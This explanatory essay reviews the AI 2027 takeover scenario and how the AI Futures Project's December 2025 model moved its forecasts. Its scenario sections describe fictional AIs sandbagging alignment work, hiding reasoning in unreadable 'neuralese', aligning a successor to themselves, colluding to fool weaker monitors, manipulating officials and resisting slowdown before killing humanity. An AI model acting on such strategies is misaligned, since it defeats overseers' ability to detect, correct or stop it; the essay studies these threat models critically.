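# What the December 2025 AI Futures update kept and dropped from the AI 2027 takeover story

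## The AI 2027 story, from automated coding to AI takeover

AI 2027 is a scenario about the near future of artificial intelligence, published on 3 April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI development. In it, a leading American company automates its programming in early 2027, automates its research a few months later, and has AI far more capable than any human by the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, AI systems take control of the world and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, people narrowly keep control. The group has since revised its dates more than once, most visibly with a new forecasting model in December 2025. How much the new dates affect the takeover story depends on the assumptions behind it, many of which are not about timing.

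Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, did governance research at OpenAI until he left in 2024. His 2021 essay forecasting what AI would look like by 2026 had held up well enough to make people curious about a sequel. His co-authors are Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded an AI policy advocacy group; Romeo Dean, then a Harvard computer science student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who volunteered to make the prose readable (AI Futures Project, *About Us*). Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI 2027* that they wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and that they started over many times before settling on a version they found plausible. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the governments and companies.

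AI 2027 consists of a scenario and a set of supplements. The scenario is one concrete story, with named (fictional) companies, votes, leaks and elections. The supplements are the research forecasts behind it, and they cover five questions: how much computing power there will be, when AI will automate coding, how fast AI will advance after that, what goals AI systems will have, and how well companies can guard their secrets. The second question is about what the group calls timelines, meaning when AI reaches a given level of ability. The third is about takeoff, the passage from automated coding or research to superintelligence.

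The AI 2027 story was only partly based on forecasts made beforehand, according to Lifland's interview on episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, released in August 2026 but recorded some months earlier. The computing forecasts came early, and the authors used them directly in the story. The work on AI goals began as a list of hypotheses, from which the authors chose the one they thought most likely. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late. They helped to space out the milestones, but otherwise mostly explained reasoning already in the draft, because moving the whole plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting.

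### The research feedback loop

The story centres on OpenBrain, a fictional company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. Its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is also fictional. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, and AI 2027 measures its success with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which AI 2027 takes to account for about half of all AI progress, with the other half coming from more computing power.

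The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In February, Chinese spies steal the model that OpenBrain is then using, Agent-2, which keeps DeepCent close behind and matters for every decision that follows. Then come four milestones within nine months:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The job of the best human coder in AI research, faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
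| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The same, for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

The case for the first date relies on the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a set success rate. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that it had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since then. They reasoned that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person years. In the story, this AI is Agent-3. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which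 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed.

All that labour raises the multiplier only to 4, because experiments also need computing power and somebody has to choose which ones to run. Agent-3 takes longer to learn how to choose well, a skill the group calls research taste, because the feedback comes slowly and there is less data. As its research taste improves, the multiplier rises to 10 by June and 25 by August. In the narrative, its successor, Agent-4, arrives in September, and each copy is better at AI research than any human (the appendix dates this milestone to August). OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human thinking speed, and a year's worth of algorithmic progress now takes a week.

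This is the first assumption the story depends on. AI does the research that improves AI, each improvement speeds up the next, and the loop runs fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. This is usually called an intelligence explosion. Critics mostly doubt the speed. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander distinguishes two kinds of bottleneck that sceptics expect. Some limit AI progress itself, such as computing power, and others limit automation, such as the time it takes to build a factory or get round a regulation. If both apply, the feedback cycle is long. Kokotajlo's usual answer, which Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, is that the forecast already includes the bottlenecks and would be even faster without them.

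AI 2027 does account for diminishing returns. Its workforce of 300,000 tireless AI researchers speeds up research by a factor of 50, not 300,000. It also accepts that the loop of AI improving AI must end. If human scientists would have exhausted the possible improvements in five to ten years, AI with a multiplier of 100 would exhaust them in 18 to 37 days. It is less clear how anyone could know the inputs. For each step between milestones, the takeoff supplement estimates how long humans alone would need, then divides by the AI speed-up. Lifland gave an example from memory on the AXRP podcast, in which three years of human work at five times the speed takes three fifths of a year. He got the speed-ups from rough calculations and surveys. The estimates of human-only years were rougher still, and he called them probably the biggest weakness of the method. The supplement also left out growth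 in the supply of chips, which by itself would make its estimated takeoff too slow.

### Misalignment without proof

A fast intelligence explosion is not yet a disaster. For that the AI has to be misaligned, which means that it has goals its developers did not intend. (The authors write freely of what their AIs want and understand, and invite readers who dislike this to add "behaves as if".)

In the story, the developers write the intended goals and rules in a document called the Spec and train each model to follow it. They first train for helpfulness and honesty, which roughly works. They then do much more training on long, difficult tasks, which gradually weakens the effects of the first stage. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe one way this might happen. A model learns to gather information and resources because that helps it serve its users. Reasoning through that justification each time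 takes computation, so training gradually removes it, and the model ends up pursuing information and resources for their own sake. Honesty suffers for a related reason. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process cannot distinguish true statements from those that only look true, so it rewards both.

In AI 2027, the models become gradually more misaligned. Agent-2 is mostly aligned but tends to flatter. Agent-3 cares more about looking good to its overseers than about doing well, but it does not plot against them. Agent-4 does plot against them, because it wants to do AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown, and it does not care about human preferences.

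The story only works if nobody can prove this. OpenBrain's researchers do find warning signs. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, its performance on some alignment tasks improves, which suggests that it had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes of its internal activity repeatedly detect signs of deception and takeover, but the probes have given false alarms before, and nobody has conclusive evidence. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and a joint committee of company and government officials meets to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. With DeepCent two months behind, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain then applies some quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the underlying problem.

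AI 2027 says its story may overrate the overseers, since it is "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4 at all. The murkiness of the evidence also depends heavily on a technical assumption. From March 2027, the models in the story stop reasoning in written English and instead pass long lists of numbers back to themselves, which humans cannot read. AI 2027 calls this neuralese and estimates that it could carry over a thousand times as much information as text. As far as its authors knew, no leading company used the technique in its best models in April 2025. If the first AIs to automate research still think in English that mostly reflects their actual reasoning, AI 2027 expects misalignment to be much easier to notice and the story to be "importantly different and more optimistic".

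### Aligning the successor

Agent-4 stays in its data centre, whereas the AI in older takeover stories tends to break out. Its job is to design the next model, Agent-5, and it sets out to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the Spec. Because Agent-4 has not sorted out its own complicated aims, it gives Agent-5 the simple goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

Lifland credits this idea to Kokotajlo and defended it on the AXRP podcast. An AI that escapes has to find computing power, most of which belongs to the leading companies, and will probably fall behind the models still inside them. The more it spreads, the more likely people are to notice and organize against it. An AI that stays and keeps its overseers' trust gets to use the company's computers, then to make its strategic decisions, and eventually to advise the government. The argument is weaker if the AI cannot shape its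 successor, because it will then lose out whether or not it escapes. Lifland thought this was the strongest case for escape.

So the story depends on Agent-4 solving alignment almost at the first attempt, just after humans have failed to. Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, objected that if alignment is hard for us, it is probably hard for AIs too. Lifland agreed that the two difficulties are related to some extent, and recalled that Agent-4 deliberately slows its capabilities work to gain time. His main answer was that Agent-4 can put far more effort into the problem than humans can, by a factor of a thousand or more. In the story, OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers with access to Agent-4, plus many copies of Agent-3 whose judgement they cannot trust. Agent-4 has 300,000 copies of itself, each better than any human researcher and running at sixty times human speed. Lifland also thought,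 with less confidence, that passing on a goal one already has might be easier than instilling a new one. These arguments don't prove that Agent-4 would succeed, but they do show that human failure at alignment would not settle whether AIs fail too.

OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Most of the systems that monitor it are older and weaker, and the only one nearly as capable, Agent-4, is colluding with it.

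### Deference, robots and the deal

Agent-5 now needs people to give it power, and they do. It is excellent at office politics. It knows what evidence would make the oversight committee slow or stop AI development, and makes sure none appears. China is falling behind and frightened, and offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President turns the offer down on OpenBrain's advice. By December Agent-5 is superintelligent and advises members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals, most of whom talk to it for hours a day.

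AI 2027 assumes that humans defer to Agent-5 because its advice is better than anyone else's, officials who refuse it lose out to rivals who take it, and nothing has gone visibly wrong so far. Kokotajlo and colleagues are not sure that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into anything it liked, but they say the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. December 2027, they write, "was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future.

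If AI takeover means that AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back, it happens around the end of 2027 in this story. AI 2027 uses the heading "Takeover" for its 2030 chapter, where the killing takes place more than two years later.

During 2028, the United States and China each set up special economic zones where AI plans everything and normal regulations do not apply. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, the Chinese AI tells the Chinese government the same about America, and both governments speed up. Human workers build the first factories, following the AI's instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The factories make robots, which build more factories. By the end of the year, production reaches a million new robots a month.

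Left to itself, this robot economy would double in size in about a year. AI 2027 bases this estimate on comparisons: the human economy takes about twenty years to double, but a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than one, and insects multiply in weeks. It acknowledges how uncertain the estimate is, comparing it to asking the inventors of the steam engine how quickly a modern car factory could produce its own weight in cars. The estimate supports the assumption of physical self-sufficiency, meaning that at some point the machines can mine, build, repair and generate power with no human help.

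By 2029 the two countries are heavily armed and want to end the standoff. They agree to replace both of their AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, which the two AIs propose and design together and which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. Both AIs are misaligned and had already agreed in 2028 to support each other against the humans, so the treaty is a bargain between them. (Lifland, speaking from memory, dated this deal to 2028. The text has it in 2029; the July 2028 deal belongs to the other ending.) People live comfortably for about a year, with cures for most diseases and a generous basic income. In mid-2030 Consensus-1, which has run out of other places to expand, kills almost everyone with a biological attack.

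### Why the AI waits until 2030

Filan asked Lifland why an AI that can do a century's thinking in six months spends two and a half years on the last step. In AI 2027, Agent-5 has little to gain from hurrying and a lot to lose. It could plausibly stage an open coup in December 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, and they still have the factories and the nuclear weapons. If it waits, its control grows each month. The only drawback is starting to settle space slightly later, which AI 2027 treats as trivial next to what the AI stands to gain. Alexander gave the same reason in Astral Codex Ten at the launch, writing that AI could move against humans as early as 2030 because by then it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

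Lifland told AXRP much the same, with less conviction about the details. The intelligence explosion takes up 2027 and an industrial explosion takes up 2028 and 2029, and the industrial explosion determines when the AI kills humans. He noted that this timing requires a "weird combination" of beliefs, because the AI must be very confident that humans will not take back control, yet not confident enough that its own industry can stand alone. He did not think the authors had worked hard on the exact timing, and said they did not feel strongly about the number of years. He also did not think the killing was a necessary part of the outcome, and put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than half.

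The extinction date is therefore one of the less certain figures in the story. It depends on guesses about how fast robots can build robots, and a faster or slower industrial build-up would change the date without changing who is in control.

### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, brings in several dozen outside researchers and questions the copies separately. The copies contradict one another, which finally gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The company then builds a weaker model, Safer-1, that reasons in English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it cannot plot because its overseers can read its thoughts. By studying it, OpenBrain finds a training method that works, and each later model helps to check the next. OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay,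 and by December 2027 DeepCent's AI is about as capable as its own. But the government has merged the rival American companies into OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, and this helps OpenBrain slowly pull ahead again in early 2028.

Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending. A deal with China follows in July, this time between an aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one that betrays its own government. Humanity survives and spreads into space. A small committee of executives and officials, including the President, controls the AI that controls nearly everything else. *Our first project*, the AI Futures Project's launch announcement, called this "utopia (sort of)".

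AI 2027 has two endings. The authors wrote the race ending first, as the course they found most plausible, and then wrote a second to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* explains that the hopeful ending was harder to write because they were now steering towards a good result from a difficult position. Lifland told AXRP that a single ending might also have made the authors look more certain of doom than they were, and that working out what success would require was useful in itself. The authors tried for some time to write a version in which humanity has years, not months, to solve alignment, but could not make the politics believable. In the hopeful ending they published, the AI turns out to be safe, but the people in charge are never sure that it is. The authors don't recommend either course, though they think the vote to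 slow down was the better choice.

### The most likely year and the median year

The title led many readers to think that the authors expected all this in 2027, but their position was a little different and depends on the distinction between a mode and a median. The mode is the most likely value, and the median is the value with half the probability on either side. The two coincide in a symmetrical forecast, but forecasts of when a technology will arrive are lopsided because it cannot arrive before today and might take decades.

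Suppose a forecaster considers nine equally likely futures, in which a milestone arrives in 2027, 2027, 2027, 2028, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2041 and 2060. The mode is 2027, which appears three times, and the median is 2030, the fifth of the nine. The forecaster can consistently say that 2027 is the most likely year and that the milestone will probably arrive after 2027.

A footnote in AI 2027 said at publication that the scenario showed "something like our mode", meaning roughly the outcome the authors thought most likely, and that their median dates for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks) were somewhat later. According to the AI Futures Project, those medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo's was 2027 when the work began and 2028 by publication. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was only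 about a one-in-five chance that events would move faster. These qualifications were easy to miss, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved them from the footnote to the front page.

A third kind of number, which causes more confusion than the other two, comes from a quick way to summarise a forecast with several steps: setting every uncertain input to its median and running the calculation once. The result looks like a median forecast but generally is not. For example, a forecast might have two stages, one after the other, each equally likely to last one, two or nine years. The median of each stage is two years, so the run with median parameters gives four. But the nine possible combinations total 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, so the true median is ten. A long delay in either stage makes the total long, and the median-parameter run leaves out that possibility.

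By the same arithmetic, the gap between two median dates can differ from the median time between the two events, as in Lifland's later forecasts. They use two milestones that do not appear in AI 2027. An automated coder (AC) can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. This is a lower bar than the superhuman coder, which must match what that staff could do if it had thirty copies of every member, each working thirty times faster. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and this is what the group now means by AGI. Lifland told AXRP that his median dates for the two were three years apart, but that his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. Subtracting the dates would therefore make his expected takeoff seem more than twice as slow as it is.

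### Is it fiction?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims made for current AI, has objected that AI 2027 is a work of fiction. He knew the project better than most critics, since the AI Futures Project thanks him among the people who reviewed the text before publication. He is plainly right about the form. The companies are invented, a professional writer worked on the prose to make it gripping, and AI 2027 itself describes much of its content as guesswork. The objection has force if the form makes the content seem more credible than it should. A vivid story with dates and vote counts feels more probable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes the whole story less probable.

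In the August 2026 interview, Lifland addressed Marcus's point without naming him. He said that on the most important matters, which were the timeline, misalignment and government involvement, he and his co-authors tried to write what they thought most likely. For finer details, they had to pick something, knowing that any particular choice would probably be wrong. He gave the AI's goals as an example, recalling that he had given the specific goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. They were included because a story about an AI with no particular goals would have been useless as an aid to thinking.

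He added that choosing the most likely event at every step would have produced a worse forecast. If there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens, the best guess for any given month is that nothing will, so a story assembled from best guesses is uneventful. But over five years the chance of at least one such event is about 84%. A realistic story has to contain some unlikely events, and Lifland suspected that AI 2027 had too few.

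This is a good defence of including details, but a weaker defence of the story's broad course, which itself depends on a chain of five assumptions. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be about a third. The chance of a takeover could be higher, since an AI might take over by another route. Still, the authors themselves are less confident about everything from the automated researcher onwards. They start their tabletop exercise in April 2027 of the story, just after the superhuman coder, because in their words it is the last period "that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction".

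Some links in the story are also backed by more work than others. Computing power, timelines and takeoff each have a quantitative supplement, which critics have challenged in detail. Alignment has a list of goals an AI might have, with arguments for each, but no method for estimating the probability that alignment fails. When Filan asked how the team had settled on a misaligned AI, Lifland said it was probably because this had been the team's median view from the start and because views are hard to change. He said he was himself "just generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well".

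## April to December 2025: why the forecast dates moved later

When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Over the next nine months, both medians moved several years later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), a post the AI Futures Project wrote to correct newspaper reports, gives the full sequence. The dates are all-things-considered forecasts, meaning that each man adjusted for whatever he thought the group's models left out.

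| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Until then, both men's dates had mostly been getting earlier. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 at publication, and his January 2026 figure only moved it back to where it had been in mid-2024.

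Kokotajlo had already moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, shortly before publication. He did so mainly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote the timelines supplement together, convinced him that several gaps would remain between an AI that does well on research benchmarks and one that can do the job.

### The June critique

In June 2025 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, having gone through the supplement's code line by line and found little support for its models in theory or past data. Lifland and Jurkovic had used two methods to date the superhuman coder. The simpler one, time-horizon extension, starts from METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, which was 15 minutes at the time, and assumes it doubles in 4.5 months. It then estimates when the horizon will be long enough for a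 superhuman coder. Lifland put the required horizon at ten years, and Jurkovic put it at about six weeks.

Most of titotal's objections concern the shape of the curve. The supplement gave about 45% probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then last 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, and infinitely many of them take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total. So the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it starts. Titotal pointed out that even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond, the curve would still predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

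Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in December, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). They accept the arithmetic but think the nanosecond example misuses the curve. If doublings get easier as AI gets more capable, an AI with a tiny horizon is much earlier on the curve, so its next doubling should take far longer than 4.5 months. They also stand by the steepening curve, and now think they should have given it more than 45%. Because METR measures tasks in human working time, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. Lifland adds that very long projects all use the same general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks should take less new ability than going from one minute to two.

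This is a decent argument that the curve eventually steepens, but a much weaker one about when, and the forecast depends on that timing. Lifland's intuition was that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, well beyond any METR had measured, and he concedes that the formula is probably too aggressive at shorter horizons.

Titotal also ran the model backwards to check its values for the past. For 2022 it gave an AI speed-up of about 0.6, as if AI tools had slowed researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the tools of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The cause was a bug in how the code filled in values between the current speed-up, about 1.1, and the superhuman coder's, which Lifland put at 8.5. Halfway there, the code took the geometric mean of the two, which made algorithmic research 3.06 times as fast. Lifland had meant to take the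 geometric mean of only the parts above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. Fixing this error alone made the median nine months later.

AI 2027 included a graph of rising time horizons, and Alexander and Kokotajlo later cited new AI models landing on its curve as mild support for the forecast. The curve was a simplified illustration, not a run of the timelines model, and it had its own bug. Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised for this, but noted that a typical run would have been lower in 2025, so the new results would have looked like stronger support. For the more complex method, the supplement showed a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement. They agreed that the write-up had not made this clear.

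The group paid $500 each to two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median for the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

Titotal and Lifland still disagree about what a model like this is good for. Titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, with superhuman coders arriving anywhere from within a year to never, and concluded that nobody should base life decisions on any of them. Lifland answers that people can't avoid guessing. Someone deciding whether to start law school is betting on when AGI will arrive, even if they never write down a number, and Lifland would rather use a flawed model plus intuition than intuition alone. A rough forecast can be worth having, and a 30% chance is large enough to plan for. But if correcting the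 code moves the median by 27 months, with hardly any new facts about AI, the model can't justify much confidence in a particular year.

### Progress in 2025

Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July, partly because of these corrections and partly because of what he calls "downlift", the evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down. Kokotajlo's move in August had more to do with how the year was going. He had been talking to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and broadly endorsed the view in Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

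Greenblatt had thought it plausible that 2025 would bring very fast progress as companies scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), perhaps with AI completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August. That didn't happen, though progress was still faster than usual. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. This wasn't fast enough to keep the earliest dates likely. Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, but he lowered his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%.

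Kokotajlo still expected faster progress than Greenblatt. Greenblatt expected a doubling about every 170 days, with a 10% to 15% chance that doublings would become twice as fast before AI could do month-long tasks reliably. Kokotajlo put the chance at about 35%. Greenblatt also expected a longer gap than Kokotajlo did, roughly two years, between AI reliably doing month-long benchmark tasks and fully automating research engineering.

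In November Kokotajlo posted that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He gave his own date as "around 2030", with lots of uncertainty. On 22 November he and his colleagues added the front-page note about their most likely year and their medians.

The post reported a change of mind, whereas the note clarified what the authors had believed in April. At least one sympathetic reader had distinguished between the most likely year and the median from the start. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about AI, Max Harms put the median version of events at around 2030 or 2031. Harms reasoned that surprises such as a war or firm regulation can slow things down much more than a hardware breakthrough can speed them up.

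### How the December model dates automated coding

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released at the end of December, covers both timelines and takeoff. Its first stage ends with the automated coder, and what follows depends less on coding and more on research taste.

The coding stage starts by extending METR's trend at a steady exponential rate to find the date when it reaches the horizon an automated coder is judged to need. For scale, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) reported that month that the best model METR had tested, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a 50% chance of completing software tasks of 2 hours 53 minutes.

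The model then adjusts this date for several factors, of which the group highlights three. Computing power, research staff and data have all been growing quickly, but some of that growth will probably slow as companies reach limits on chips, investment, energy and recruitment. That slowdown makes the date later. AI's help with research makes it earlier, though nobody knows by how much. Anthropic researchers had reported in a survey that AI more than doubled their productivity, but METR had found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

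The remaining correction is for faster-than-exponential growth, as in the April model. Here the time horizon depends on "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The model measures growth in effective compute in factors of ten. With Lifland's median setting, each doubling of the horizon needs 8% fewer factors of ten than the one before. An infinite series of doublings then needs only 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5 times as many as the first, so the horizon still becomes infinite after a finite amount of progress. Users who doubt this can switch to a steady exponential. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, the switch delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, as it seemed to have been doing recently, even the steady exponential gives 2030.

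Because all of these inputs are uncertain, the group runs the model many times with different values. With Lifland's inputs, the median date for the automated coder is late 2030. His own forecast is mid-2032, because he expects the model to contain mistakes he doesn't know about and thinks a shortage of good training data might slow progress. He made a similar adjustment in April, when he forecast the superhuman coder for 2030 although the group's models gave 2027 and 2028, and he was glad he had.

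### Where the five years came from

The AI Futures Project returned to the superhuman coder, the milestone it had used in April, to compare its new model with the old one. The old time-horizon method gives January 2027, and the new model gives December 2031. Each date comes from a single run with every input set to Lifland's median, so it is not quite a median forecast, and neither date is what Lifland believed. Both runs also assume that the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. If growth in the old model is exponential instead, it gives September 2028, and the difference shrinks to three and a quarter years.

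| What changed | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for the model's inputs, mostly about the time horizon | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Treating computing power for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year |

Two changes account for the two years in the second row. First, the new model includes diminishing returns, which the old timelines model left out by accident. The old model implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research and kept it there, software would improve twice as fast forever. Second, AI short of a superhuman coder speeds up research less in the new model than in the old one. About half of this reduction comes from fixing the interpolation bug. The rest comes from replacing the interpolation method, which was more optimistic than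 the new model even when coded as Lifland intended.

The last row describes a related mistake. The old model included only labour as an input to software progress and left out the computing power that experiments need.

New evidence about AI explains little of the five-year shift. The 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland's old settings predicted, which accounts for 0.6 years. This is the only piece of evidence whose effect the group quantifies, and even it is a bit unclear, because the comparison ignores METR's 50% measure, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had done well. The lower projections for computing power and staff may also reflect some new evidence. But the group says that better modelling changed its views more than the new data did.

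Most of the delay comes from correcting the April model, which had overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all of the coding. The later dates are therefore not mainly a sign that AI disappointed in 2025. The correction does weaken the AI 2027 story, because OpenBrain relies on the research feedback loop to reach a superhuman coder by March 2027. It doesn't rule that date out, since the new model, with Lifland's inputs, gives a 9% chance that the superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median.

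The forecasters' own dates moved less than the model's. Between April and January, Lifland's median for AGI moved about four years later and Kokotajlo's two or three. Lifland had already allowed for errors in the old model, and Kokotajlo had never relied on it as heavily. In December, Kokotajlo said the new model conflicted with his intuition that the automated coder could not be more than five years away. He thought his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model.

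### Kokotajlo's doubts about the time-horizon trend

He was "quite nervous about relying so much on the METR horizon trend", even though he thought it was the best single source of evidence. One problem is deciding what horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Those thresholds are about ten doublings apart, so the choice between them moves the date by six years at a steady seven months per doubling, and by nearly three and a half years at four months per doubling.

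Kokotajlo was also unsure how to interpret the recent speed-up. It might be the start of the steepening that the theory predicts, or it might be a temporary result of companies scaling up reinforcement learning, which they began doing rapidly in 2024. They can't keep up that pace once reinforcement learning takes up most of their training compute. Other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to grow faster than exponentially, which favoured the second explanation. Kokotajlo leaned towards it and expected the trend to slow within a year or two, though he still thought the first was plausible.

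As he understood it, the people who set the human times for METR's longer tasks tended to be more skilled, which makes those tasks hard to compare with the shorter ones. A quirk in the curve-fitting also means that an AI can get better at some tasks and end up with a shorter measured horizon. He doubted that either issue made much difference. He was more worried about cost, since each doubling requires METR to build longer tasks and pay people to complete them. He feared that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027. At the time when it mattered most, forecasters might then be unable to tell whether the horizon was growing at a steady exponential rate or heading towards infinity.

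Kokotajlo would have preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, but nobody had measured this well every six months for the past few years. He also gave some weight to the much cruder method of extending AI companies' revenue growth until their revenue makes up most of the world economy. Revenue of about $20 billion, growing roughly fourfold a year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Every fast-growing technology sector so far has levelled off well before reaching that size, but the date was at least close to the model's.

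He also had some private information that suggested somewhat earlier dates, and he planned to revisit the forecast within about three months. In the meantime, he kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides. As of 30 December 2025, he gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of there still being no AGI in 2050.

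## December 2025: the intelligence explosion in the new model

The December update kept the intelligence explosion, but as one possible outcome among several. AI 2027 describes a single explosion, which takes OpenBrain from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months. In the AI Futures Model, AI still automates coding and then research at a leading company, and each improvement helps produce the next. But in only some of the AI Futures Project's simulations does the company get from fully automated research to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration dies out, and the company doesn't reach superintelligence until it has more computing power.

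Stage 1 estimates when the automated coder arrives, and stages 2 and 3 make up takeoff. Stage 2 runs from the automated coder to AI that can do all of the research, and stage 3 runs from there to superintelligence. The model uses the same equations throughout, and the stages only mark where something new starts to matter.

### Why faster coding is not enough

An automated coder can implement any experiment a researcher asks for, but choosing the experiments still takes research taste. In the new model, research taste also includes setting the overall direction and learning from the results. Stage 2 ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which has the taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers obsolete.

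In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains the limits of coding with a thought experiment. Suppose a company had unlimited coding labour but only its present chips and research taste. It could write the code for any experiment instantly, but it would have no more computing power to run experiments and would choose them no better than before. As Lifland remembered it, the speed-up from infinite coding labour in the new model is about 15. OpenBrain's multiplier rises to about 50, which coding alone could not achieve in that model.

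Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected a similar bottleneck, naming the time experiments take to run as the main constraint on faster progress. Adding coders also brings diminishing returns. In the AI Futures Model, having a hundred times as many coders has about the same effect as having the original coders work ten times as fast.

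Better taste helps more because it raises the value of every experiment. The model defines taste so that a company with five times as much of it gets five times as much value from the same computing power. Lifland accepts that taste must also have a limit, but he expects any very fast explosion to come mostly from better taste.

Stage 2 is short if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if AI already has good research taste when the automated coder arrives, and if its taste then improves quickly. The company gains little while AI can replace only its weakest researchers. It gains much more once AI has better taste than almost everyone there, because the whole company's taste then improves as fast as the AI's. With Kokotajlo's settings, coding labour is effectively ten times faster by May 2030, and AI then has about the taste of the median researcher at an AI company. Kokotajlo thought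 this combination sounded about right.

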